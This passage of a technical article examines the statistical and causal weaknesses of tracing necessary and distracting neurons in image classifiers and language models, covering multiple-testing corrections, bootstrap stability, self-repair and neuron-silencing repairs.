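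A better approach is to set a minimum size for an effect that matters. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the mean effect runs from about −0.036 to −0.004. An analyst who cares only about effects of at least 0.1 in size could say that this one is real but too small to matter. Using more images would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't make a tiny effect important.

### Eighty-four tests at once

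A 5% threshold allows a false alarm in one test out of twenty. If none of the 84 neurons in LeNet's last hidden layer had any effect, about four would still pass, two as necessary and two as distracting. A neuron wrongly labelled necessary there becomes a target for the layer below, which can cause further errors. Ahmad and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests.

In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the many tests involved, the standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after that study, reports a similar result for an untrained BERT, in which some summaries of the activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

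The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 84 neurons, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.06%. A neuron then needs a *t*-value beyond about ±3.5 to pass, so the one with *t* = −2.5 no longer does. Bleher explains that this correction limits the probability of any false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass, so more real effects pass. Bleher found that the choice of correction made little difference in his tests, because the p-values of accepted and rejected candidates differed by several orders of magnitude.

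Strict thresholds can miss neurons that carry much the same signal, since each adds little to the others. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) proposes testing groups of neurons first. The analyst uses separate data to arrange the neurons in a tree of similar groups, then tests a smaller group only if the larger group containing it has passed. The threshold is 5% for the whole layer and shrinks in proportion to group size, so it would be 1.25% for a group of 21 neurons in a layer of 84. The method tests whether a group has information about the right answer that the rest of the layer lacks, rather than measuring the effects of cuts, but the same tree could be used to organize a trace.

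Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove effects that are real but unrelated to the decision. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, measured how common these effects are in Qwen3-14B, a language model assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records. The model has 1,600 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Saha Roy removed heads at positions in ordinary prose, where the model was not choosing a code, and measured how this changed the model's preference for a randomly chosen letter. Even after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 309 heads significantly supported the letter and 282 opposed it.

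Saha Roy subtracted these effects, as a baseline, from the effects at real decisions. When Saha Roy tested one half of the baseline positions against the other half, no head passed. For an image classifier, one could subtract a neuron's average effect on the scores of the other classes from its effect on the score for "3". A neuron that raises every score equally would then not count as specific support for "3".

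*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends another baseline, the same network with random weights. This comparison is demanding for backward tracing because neurons with positive weights to a class score also support that score in a random ReLU network, and many would pass a test against zero. To show that training produced the structure in a graph, the analyst would have to find effects that are larger than those in the random network or that form a different pattern.

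### Why 1,000 runs agreed

Ahmad and colleagues tested the reliability of their graphs on ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt by repeating the analysis 1,000 times. They used partial cuts, with *β* drawn at random from within 0.01 of a central value, which they raised every ten runs from 0.01 to 0.5. Of the neurons that appeared in at least one run, 98% to 100% appeared in all of them. They conclude that the graphs' signals are trustworthy and that the method is insensitive to the strength of the intervention.

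In the last hidden layer, simple algebra guarantees most of this agreement. Multiplying a neuron's weight *w* by *β* changes the score by (*β* − 1)*wa*, where *a* is the activation. If *ā* is the mean activation over the images and *s*<sub>*a*</sub> its standard deviation, then for any *β* below 1

$$t = \frac{(\beta-1)\,w\,\bar{a}}{(1-\beta)\,|w|\,s_a/\sqrt{n}} = -\operatorname{sign}(w)\,\frac{\bar{a}\,\sqrt{n}}{s_a}$$

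The factor *β* cancels out. Halving the connection in the earlier example changes the mean effect to −0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.04, but *t* is still −2.5. A comparison with the rest of the layer would not change either, because every effect in the layer shrinks by the same factor.

The size of the weight also cancels out. A neuron with a weight of 0.001 has the same *t*-value as one with a weight of 1 if their activations are the same, even though its effect is a thousand times smaller. In this layer, *t* measures how steady a neuron's activation is across the images, not how much the neuron matters. A ReLU neuron passes the test even if it fires on only four of 100 images, as long as it fires equally strongly on each.

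The agreement is better evidence deeper in the network, where the effect need not be proportional to the cut. The experiment shows that this lack of proportionality seldom changes which neurons pass. It still provides little evidence about whether a neuron passed by chance, because the paper describes varying only *β* and not the images. A neuron that passed because of an unlucky choice of images would probably pass in all 1,000 runs.

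### New images and retrained networks

A harder test would be to repeat the trace on new images. An analyst who has no more images can approximate this with the bootstrap. The analyst draws 100 images at random from the original 100 with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and repeats the analysis on them. After several hundred repetitions, the range spanned by the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

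In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) measured how strongly one attention head affects another along 11 routes in a small transformer that recognizes sprays of particles from top quarks. They estimated an interval for each effect using 500 resamples of 2,000 particle sprays. The strongest effect was 1.454, with an interval from 1.417 to 1.494. The effects fell into three groups whose intervals did not overlap, so the order of the groups is unlikely to depend on the choice of data. The intervals cannot show whether a route helps or hinders, because each effect is the length of the difference between two lists of activations, and a length is never negative.

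A graph can change from one data sample to another even when each effect in it is measured precisely. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in three language models using 100 bootstrap datasets. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561. Two sets of 13 neurons with that overlap would share about nine.

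When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects of single connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With 100 inputs, that would give a *t*-value of 20. But their circuit searches used faster, noisier approximations and then applied a cut-off to decide which connections to keep. Small changes near a cut-off can add or remove many connections. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. Two sets of 13 would have to share at least 12 members to meet that threshold.

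An effect can even change sign from one sample to another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of connections in one model and 6.5% in another had both positive and negative scores across ten samples. They kept only connections whose confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a threshold. But they calculated that interval by dividing the spread of the bootstrap averages by the square root of the number of resamples. The spread is already the standard error, so dividing it again makes the interval about three times too narrow with ten resamples, and more resampling would shrink it toward zero without any new data.

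*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) accounts for uncertainty by repeating the search for an image classifier's circuit on 1,000 random subsets of a class's images. Each image has a 60% chance of being left out of a subset. A neuron is in the circuit if more than 95% of the searches include it, out if more than 95% exclude it, and otherwise undecided. These settings guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one image would not change a decision that a neuron is in or out. The guarantee is modest, but the procedure works with any search method, including backward tracing.

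The time needed for resampling would depend on the network. In the last hidden layer, resampling requires no new cuts because the analyst already has every neuron's effect on every image. In deeper layers, a different sample may produce different targets, which would require new cuts. At the published speeds, 100 complete traces would take about 38 minutes for LeNet on MNIST and 12 days for ResNet50V2.

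Neurons are also hard to compare across retrained networks, because their numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Neuron 31 in one network need not correspond to neuron 31 in another, so the analyst must match neurons by what they respond to. Rai and Ganguly trained their transformer with five random seeds and report that the same six numbered heads were the most important each time. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the starting weights were random and independent. Perhaps the runs shared their starting weights, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence of what training reliably produces.

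The analyst's choices may affect the result more than the sample of prompts does. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran thousands of circuit searches on GPT-2 small for a single task, varying settings such as the ablation method and the output measure. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, partly because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Mahale also summarized each circuit by its size and the layers it mainly used. The summaries from two searches differed 73% of the time. When the circuits had the same size, they differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits of equal size. Fixing the sample of prompts hardly reduced the disagreement, whereas fixing the output measure lowered it from 73% to 59%.

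## When is a neuron necessary for a decision?

Ahmad and colleagues call a neuron necessary if cutting its connections to the targets significantly lowers the score. Ordinarily, a condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome can't occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome by itself. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient. A lower score doesn't show that a neuron is necessary or sufficient in these ordinary senses.

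### A lower score can come with a firmer decision

Suppose a classifier scores an image 10 for "3", 6 for "8" and far less for every other digit. Cutting a neuron then lowers the score for "3" by 1 and the score for "8" by 2. The neuron counts as necessary because cutting it lowers the score for "3". But the cut also widens the lead of "3" over "8" from 4 to 5 and raises the probability of "3" from 98.2% to 99.3%.

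This cannot happen in the first step of a trace, where the analyst cuts only the connection to the score for "3" and all other scores stay the same. In deeper layers, the targets feed all ten class scores, so a cut can change the other scores too.

Many studies therefore measure the difference between two scores, called the logit difference or margin. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, and the margin has a direct link to the probabilities:

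$$y_3 - y_8 = \ln\frac{p_3}{p_8}$$

The drawback is that the analyst has to choose a rival answer, and a neuron may help "3" against "8" but hurt it against "5". The network's answer can also change to one outside the chosen pair. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) removed several components at once from a small transformer, and in the worst cases 47.5% of its answers were neither of the two that the margin compared.

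A shrinking margin doesn't change the decision until it reaches zero. Khemais proves that in a network whose margin is a sum of separate contributions, a cut flips the decision if and only if it removes more than the whole margin. If "3" leads by 4 and cutting a neuron reduces the lead by 1, that neuron is not strictly necessary for the answer "3". In a traced graph, "necessary" means only that the neuron supports the score.

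### Sufficient but not necessary

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measure both properties as matters of degree. They pair a prompt containing a logic puzzle with a corrupted version in which a changed fact or rule calls for a different next token. *D* is the margin of the original token over the corrupted one. To measure how far an attention head is sufficient, they run the corrupted prompt but give the head its activation from the original prompt:

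$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the head restores nothing, and 1 means it restores the full margin. The necessity test puts the corrupted activation into the original run and measures how much of the margin disappears. For each type of reasoning decision, about 3% of the heads together restored most of the original behaviour in the sufficiency test and removed most of it in the necessity test. "Sufficient" is relative here, because the rest of the network keeps running and contributes to the decision.

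A unit can also be sufficient to switch an answer without being necessary to keep it. In the smallest case of a construction by Khemais, the margin is the sum of two units, and the answer is A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. On one input, both units equal −0.5, so the sum is −1 and the answer is B. On another, both equal 1 and the answer is A. If we run the first input but give either unit its value from the second, the sum becomes 0.5 and the answer switches to A. If we set either unit to zero instead, the sum is −0.5 and the answer is still B.

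The tests disagree because they measure different quantities. Swapping adds the difference between the unit's values on the two inputs, here 1.5, while zeroing removes only its value on the current input, here −0.5. Khemais found the same pattern in a trained transformer. Swapping one layer's output flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but the network still answered 57% of inputs correctly after the weights feeding that output were ablated.

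### Two causes that hide each other

Removing one thing and seeing whether the outcome changes follows the counterfactual theory of causation. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 version, an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) describes two problems that interpretability research inherits from this theory.

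The first is overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test, neither rock was a cause.

Two neurons can do the same. Let

$$z = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

with *a* = *b* = 1, which gives *z* = 1. Cutting *a* leaves 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, and so does cutting *b*. Cutting both gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. A trace would label both neurons neutral and also miss every lower neuron that acts only through them.

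The two neurons mask each other's effects because *z* stops rising once *a* + *b* reaches 1. The raw score is a weighted sum with no such plateau, so the effects of cutting two neurons in the last hidden layer add up, and masking starts in the layer before it.

Using varied images reduces this problem. On an image that activates *a* but not *b*, cutting *a* takes *z* from 1 to 0. If *z* feeds the score directly, four such images in 100 are just enough for *a* to pass the significance test, with a *t*-value of about −2.0. The trace would then classify *a* as necessary, even though cutting it changes nothing on the other 96 images. Mueller recommends diverse data for finding such causes, but a trace uses images of a single class.

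It is uncertain how often trained networks contain such pairs. Mueller argues that redundancy is common, since researchers can remove much of a network with little loss of performance. But Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

Even in that milder case, removing one neuron at a time may have little visible effect if each neuron contributes only a tiny share. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how a Gemma language model detects that researchers have pushed its activations toward some concept. Many internal features carry evidence of the disturbance, but each contributes little to the model's decision that something is unusual. Ablating these features in bulk reduced the model's accuracy at naming the concept from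 57.7% to 38.3%. The changes were gradual and required ablating hundreds of thousands of features. The paper's interpretation is that the representation is collective and redundant.

### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller's second problem is that dependence does not always carry over from one link of a chain to the next. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

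The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has given conditions under which such a chain does hold. In one version, suppose *A* affects *B* and *B* affects *C*. Then *C* depends on *A* if two things are true:

1. For every value that *B* can take, some value of *A* produces it.
2. Every causal path from *A* to *C* runs through *B*.

Mueller explains why neurons rarely meet these conditions. A neuron usually receives input from many others, so no single input neuron can set it to every possible value. Signals can also reach the output without passing through it. In LeNet, a neuron in the first fully connected layer has 84 routes to the score for "3", one through each neuron of the last hidden layer. The conditions are more plausible for a bottleneck, such as the complete set of activations passed from one transformer layer to the next, but a unit that large is hard to interpret.

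Backward tracing avoids the hiker fallacy, which here would mean concluding that *A* matters for the score because *A* changes *B* and *B* changes the score. Ahmad and colleagues measure the score itself after every cut. The individual connections drawn in the finished graph are less certain, because the analyst cuts all of a neuron's connections to the targets together and never tests one alone.

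The drawback is that the trace drops neurons that explain why a later neuron is active but have no net effect on the score. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had mapped how it continues numbered lists, for example with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They worked with features, which an auxiliary network extracts from the activations to make them easier to interpret. One feature in layer 3 responded to sequences and promoted the next item, but the map showed nothing leading into it.

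Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output, instead of the difference between two next-token scores. The new map contained a chain that led from features for particular numbers to features for sequences of numbers in any order, and then to features for increasing sequences. A second chain led from features for commas in general to features for commas inside lists of numbers. These findings support the view that the layer-3 feature handles succession and suggest that it deals mainly with numbers.

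The search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts. Keeping every local link would soon make a map unreadable. Mueller suggests keeping at least some of these links when the aim is to predict how a model will generalize, but thinks that components that directly affect the output may be enough for pruning or editing.

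The same remedy could apply to backward tracing. After tracing the score for "3", an analyst could trace the activation of each necessary neuron in the last hidden layer. For LeNet, this would take 13 more traces, or about five minutes at the published speed.

### When the network makes up for the loss

Suppose now that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. Mueller says that single ablations would reveal the first cause but not the backup. That is true only if the backup is weaker, because if it is a perfect substitute, ablating the first cause changes nothing either.

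Researchers have found partial backups in language models and call the phenomenon self-repair. To measure it, they compare two effects of an ablation. The total effect is the change in the output when all later components can respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original value. Their difference is the repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect}$$

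*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3.

In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* measured how a language model with 7 billion parameters compensates for ablated layers when completing factual statements. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, the cause suggested in an earlier theory. Dropout switches off random neurons during training.

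Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads in several model families on general text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, so ablating a head that directly supported the score raised it. In a backward trace, such an overshoot would make a helpful neuron look distracting.

When a component is ablated, the rest of the network can partly repair the loss, and this repair has at least two causes. Layer normalization divides activations by their overall size, so removing a component that agrees with the rest reduces the divisor and enlarges what remains. This accounted for perhaps 30% of the repair. The other cause was a small number of neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. If a head adds *x* to a score and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, ablating the head stops both, and the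 score falls by only 0.3*x*.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked harder for the backups in GPT-2 small, using the kind of sentence that Li and Janson used, but with "Mary" as the right continuation. Three heads do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Ablating all three reduced the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

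Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test that examines one component at a time in the intact network. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with the three main heads present and again with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.603 for ranking by ordinary single ablations.

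Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything wakes up at all. (This is a different Ahmad from the one behind the tracing method.) They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then turned down the signal of these core neurons in steps. A dose *λ* of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false partner, and −1 is the partner's value. The contribution *E* of a later component followed nearly a straight line:

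$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. For example, a component with own = 1 and *γ* = −2 contributes −1 in the intact network and +1 at a dose of 0. The component was already opposing the core neurons, and weakening them removed that opposition without switching anything on. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

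Gong and colleagues' result fits this account fairly well, since their backups contributed more with each main head removed, as a proportional response would. But Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu studied mainly one task at a single answer position. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalization, far below the earlier 30%, though the two figures are hard to compare because the tasks and measurements differ.

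None of these experiments used an image classifier. LeNet has no layer normalization, so it cannot self-repair that way, but ConvNeXt does have it. Any network with several layers can contain later neurons that oppose earlier ones, and the trace lets all of them respond.

An intervention can also make a part look more important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region used for song disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recovered. The sudden change had disrupted downstream circuits. The measured effect of an intervention therefore combines what the part does with how the rest of the system reacts.

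### Groups, averages and frozen layers

One remedy is to cut neurons in groups. In LeNet, testing every pair within each layer below the last hidden one would take 7,275 tests, or about 12 minutes per digit, compared with 23 seconds for the ordinary trace. Testing pairs would detect *a* and *b* in the earlier example, but it would miss three neurons if any one of them could make up for the loss of the other two. Testing every combination is infeasible, since a layer of 84 neurons has about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> combinations.

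The approach of Gong and colleagues takes less computation. An analyst could cut all the necessary neurons in a layer and retest the others, which roughly doubles the work. This finds backups for causes that the trace has already found, but it does not help with *a* and *b* because the first round finds neither.

Mueller also recommends the reverse test, activating a neuron where it is normally inactive. The table applies both tests to *a* in the earlier example, where either neuron is enough for *z*, and in a second example, where *z* needs both neurons.

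| | Either is enough: *z* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) | Both needed: *z* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut *a* when both are on | 0 | −1 |
| Cut both | −1 | −1 |
| Turn on *a* when both are off | +1 | 0 |
| Average effect of cutting *a*, before or after *b* | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Cutting finds *a* only where it is necessary, and activating finds it only where it is sufficient, so a complete search needs both tests.

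The last row is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a neuron's effect over every order in which the analyst could remove the neurons. This average prevents one cause from masking another, but it is the same in both columns, so it no longer shows whether *a* was necessary or sufficient. Exact values are practical only for small groups. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested all 31 combinations of five heads chosen for each type of problem. In some cases one head accounted for most of the effect, while in others it took all five.

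To keep later components from compensating for a removed one (self-repair), an analyst can freeze them at their original values. When Gong and colleagues did this to the eight known backups after removing the three main heads, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalization. But freezing all later components also blocks the normal path from early neurons to the output. In LeNet, which has no skip connections, every neuron below the last hidden layer would then have exactly zero effect. An analyst therefore has to choose what to freeze, for instance only the neurons outside the traced graph.

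### Needed, or carrying the information?

A network may need a neuron that carries little information about the input, like the earlier one whose activation stays near 5. To separate being needed from carrying information, *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, with a swap, which replaces it with the component's output from another prompt. The paper classifies the component as a carrier of content if the swap does more damage. If zero ablation does more damage, the network depends mainly on the component's presence.

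In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". The researchers replaced the output of the model's first MLP layer, a block of ordinary neurons, with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", dropped from first place to 95th. Over 500 pairs of prompts, swapping this layer's output caused 2.3 times as much squared change in the margin as zeroing it. Among the model's 24 layers of attention and MLP neurons, this layer ranked ninth by the effect of zeroing but first by the difference between the effects of swapping and zeroing.

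Guo and colleagues then varied which prompts they swapped. The damage fell by more than half when both prompts asked about the same kind of fact, but only by about a fifth when they shared a subject. The layer therefore seems to carry mostly what the question asks rather than its subject. Swapping deliberately uses what Li and Janson call spoofing, so a large effect shows that later layers respond to the content, but not that the component is indispensable.

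Quirke sets a stricter standard for claims about what a component carries. A group of five heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B looked like a mechanism for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Restoring the leading head's original activations across the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from ablating it.

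If that head carried the instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have pushed the model toward the sum. This raised the sum's log-probability by 1.209, but using an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying general context rather than the instruction to add. Roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type received the full test. Quirke found no clean transfer in any of them, but cautions that untested components may still carry such instructions.

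An analyst could test a traced neuron in a similar way by running the network on an image of a 3 and replacing the neuron's activation with its activation from an image of an 8. If the network's answer moves toward "8", and moves less when the replacement comes from another image of a 3, the neuron carries information that distinguishes the two digits.

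## What makes a neuron distracting, and does silencing it help?

A neuron is distracting only relative to the score under study. For example, a neuron that lowers the score for "3" may be the one the network uses to recognize an 8.

In the last hidden layer, training makes some distracting neurons almost inevitable. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class. For one image, its gradient with respect to the weight from neuron *j* to class *k* is

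$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w_{jk}} = a_j\,(p_k - t_k)$$

where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the neuron's activation, *p*<sub>*k*</sub> the probability of class *k*, and *t*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to one and so do the *t*<sub>*k*</sub>, so the gradients for the ten digits sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of a neuron's ten outgoing weights, which starts close to zero. A neuron can gain weight toward one digit only by losing the same amount across the others.

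The sign of a single weight is also partly arbitrary. Adding 2 to all ten of a neuron's outgoing weights raises every score equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But a weight of −1.5 to "3" becomes +0.5, and the neuron changes from distracting to necessary. Comparing the neuron's weight to "3" with its average weight to all ten digits is safer.

### Four reasons for a positive effect

Suppose a neuron lowers the score for "3" on images of a 3. The table gives four possible reasons, with invented examples.

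| Reason | Example | Likely result of silencing the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a rival class | It responds to closed loops, as in an 8 | The network recognizes more 3s but misreads more 8s as "3" |
| A misleading feature | It responds to thick strokes, which were rare among the 3s in the training data | The network recognizes more thick 3s, at little cost |
| Noise from training | It responds to quirks of a few mislabelled images | A small gain or none |
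| Useful restraint | It lowers whichever score is leading | Right answers become more confident, and so do wrong ones |

The average effect on images of a 3 is positive in every row, so the analyst can't use it to tell the reasons apart. They also need the neuron's effects on the other scores and on images of other digits. For example, if cutting a neuron lowers the score for "8" on images of an 8, the neuron is probably evidence for the rival digit 8.

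Ahmad and colleagues call distracting neurons "noisy" and "harmful", and noise is the explanation that best fits those names. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, looked for such neurons by separating training data into probably clean and probably corrupted examples, then using regression to find the neurons most sensitive to the corrupted ones. They removed those neurons and trained the rest of the network further on the clean examples. On CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than with standard retraining. The gain comes from the whole procedure, so it doesn't show what silencing the neurons would achieve by itself.

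### The neuron that holds a distractor down

Tracing stops at distracting neurons, because only necessary neurons become targets for the layer below. In the worked network from earlier, the upper layer and the score were

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 - g_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2g_2 - g_3)$$

$$y = 2h_1 + h_2 - 1.5h_3$$

The trace labelled *h*<sub>3</sub> distracting. It labelled *g*<sub>3</sub> neutral because *g*<sub>3</sub> connects only to *h*<sub>3</sub>. The next table shows what happens if we remove a lower neuron entirely instead of cutting only its connections to the targets.

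| Neuron removed | First image, *g* = (2, 1, 1), score 3.5 | Second image, *g* = (3, 1, 2), score 8 |
|---|---|---|
| *g*<sub>2</sub> | 6 (effect +2.5) | 9 (effect +1) |
| *g*<sub>3</sub> | 2 (effect −1.5) | 5 (effect −3) |

On the first image, removing *g*<sub>3</sub> raises *h*<sub>3</sub> from 1 to 2, which lowers the score by 1.5. So *g*<sub>3</sub> was helping by suppressing a distractor. The trace also underestimates the harm done by *g*<sub>2</sub>. Removing *g*<sub>2</sub> raises the score by 2.5, of which 1 comes through *h*<sub>2</sub> and 1.5 through *h*<sub>3</sub>, but the trace measured only the effect through *h*<sub>2</sub>.

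On the second image, *h*<sub>3</sub> is inactive, so cutting its connection to the score has no effect. But this distractor is inactive only because *g*<sub>3</sub> suppresses it, and *g*<sub>3</sub> contributes most on this image, where the distractor seems harmless.

One remedy is to test each lower neuron a second time, cutting its connections to the distracting neurons above. On the first image, this gives +1.5 for *g*<sub>2</sub> and −1.5 for *g*<sub>3</sub>. In LeNet, it would add 142 tests to the original 226, increasing the time for one digit from 23 seconds to about 37. Another remedy is to cut all of a neuron's connections at once, as C-SWAP does. This also identifies *g*<sub>3</sub> as helpful but combines a neuron's separate effects into one number.

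### Can silencing distractors repair a network?

Ahmad and colleagues suggest repairing a network without retraining it by either setting the distracting neurons to zero or cutting their connections to the necessary neurons in the next layer. They tried this on LeNet for all ten digits, and on ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt for ten animal classes from ImageNet. For each class, they silenced a growing share of its distracting neurons in all layers and measured accuracy on test images.

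They report that this improved class prediction and corrected wrong answers, but they show the results only as curves and give no numbers in the text. They also label the silenced neurons "noisy/irrelevant" on the axes, so the masks may have included some neutral neurons.

Each class has its own mask, and LeNet has a separate curve for each digit. This suggests that accuracy was measured only on images of the class whose mask was applied, and the paper reports nothing about how each mask affects the other classes. If so, the test can reward a bias toward that class, because a network that answers "3" to every image would get every 3 right.

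Cutting negative connections from the last hidden layer to the score for "3" can't produce a bad result on such a test. ReLU outputs are never negative, so each cut either raises that score or leaves it unchanged on every image, and it doesn't change the other scores. The network will still recognize every 3 it recognized before. It can't recognize any more images of other digits, and it may start to misread some as "3". Adding a positive constant to the score for "3" would have the same kind of effect without any tracing.

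Setting a whole neuron to zero comes with no such guarantee, but it can produce the same bias. For example, a neuron might have a weight of −1 to "3" and +2 to "8".

| Image | Activation | Scores for "3" and "8" before | Scores after silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untidy 3 | 1 | 4 and 5, answer "8" | 5 and 3, answer "3" |
| Ordinary 8 | 2 | 5 and 7, answer "8" | 7 and 3, answer "3" |

Silencing the neuron corrects the first image and spoils the second. A test on images of a 3 would count only the first.

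The masks are also hard to use in practice, because the user would have to know that an image shows a 3 before choosing the mask for "3". Applying all ten masks at once would not solve this, because a neuron that distracts from one digit usually supports another. A fairer test would apply a single mask to images of every class, and compare the result with silencing the same number of random neurons and with adding a constant to the score.

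### Repairs that checked for side effects

In an older experiment, Ghorbani and Zou (2020, *Neuron Shapley*) also examined images other than the ones they meant to improve. They estimated the Shapley values of an image classifier's filters, using a measure of performance instead of a class score. A filter with a negative value lowers performance on average. They removed filters by average ablation.

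Ghorbani and Zou's network identified gender from photographs of faces. It was 98.0% accurate on CelebA, the celebrity photographs it was trained on, but only 54.7% accurate on black women in a second dataset, PPB. They used accuracy on PPB as the measure of performance and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA fell slightly.

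This is much better evidence for repair than a gain on one class, but accuracy may have fallen for men in PPB. Ghorbani and Zou describe PPB as representing black women, white women, black men and white men equally. In that case, the gain of 27.2 points for black women accounts for the whole rise of 6.8 points in the average. White women also gained substantially, so the two groups of men must together have lost about as many points as white women gained.

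In a second experiment, they looked for the filters that attackers exploit when making tiny changes to an image to alter the network's answer. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%, so some of the removed filters had been useful. The modified network was still vulnerable to new attacks designed for it.

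Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, took side effects into account when choosing what to remove. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output's score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer. For each neuron in OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters, they compared its average relevance for two sets of prompts:

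$$R_{\text{diff}} = R_{\text{general}} - R_{\text{undesired}}$$

The general set contained 128 ordinary prompts, and the undesired set contained 93 prompts that had produced highly toxic responses. Neurons with the lowest difference matter for toxic responses but little for ordinary text. Removing 100 of them, about 0.3% of the total, significantly reduced average toxicity and left perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, unchanged on Wikipedia text.

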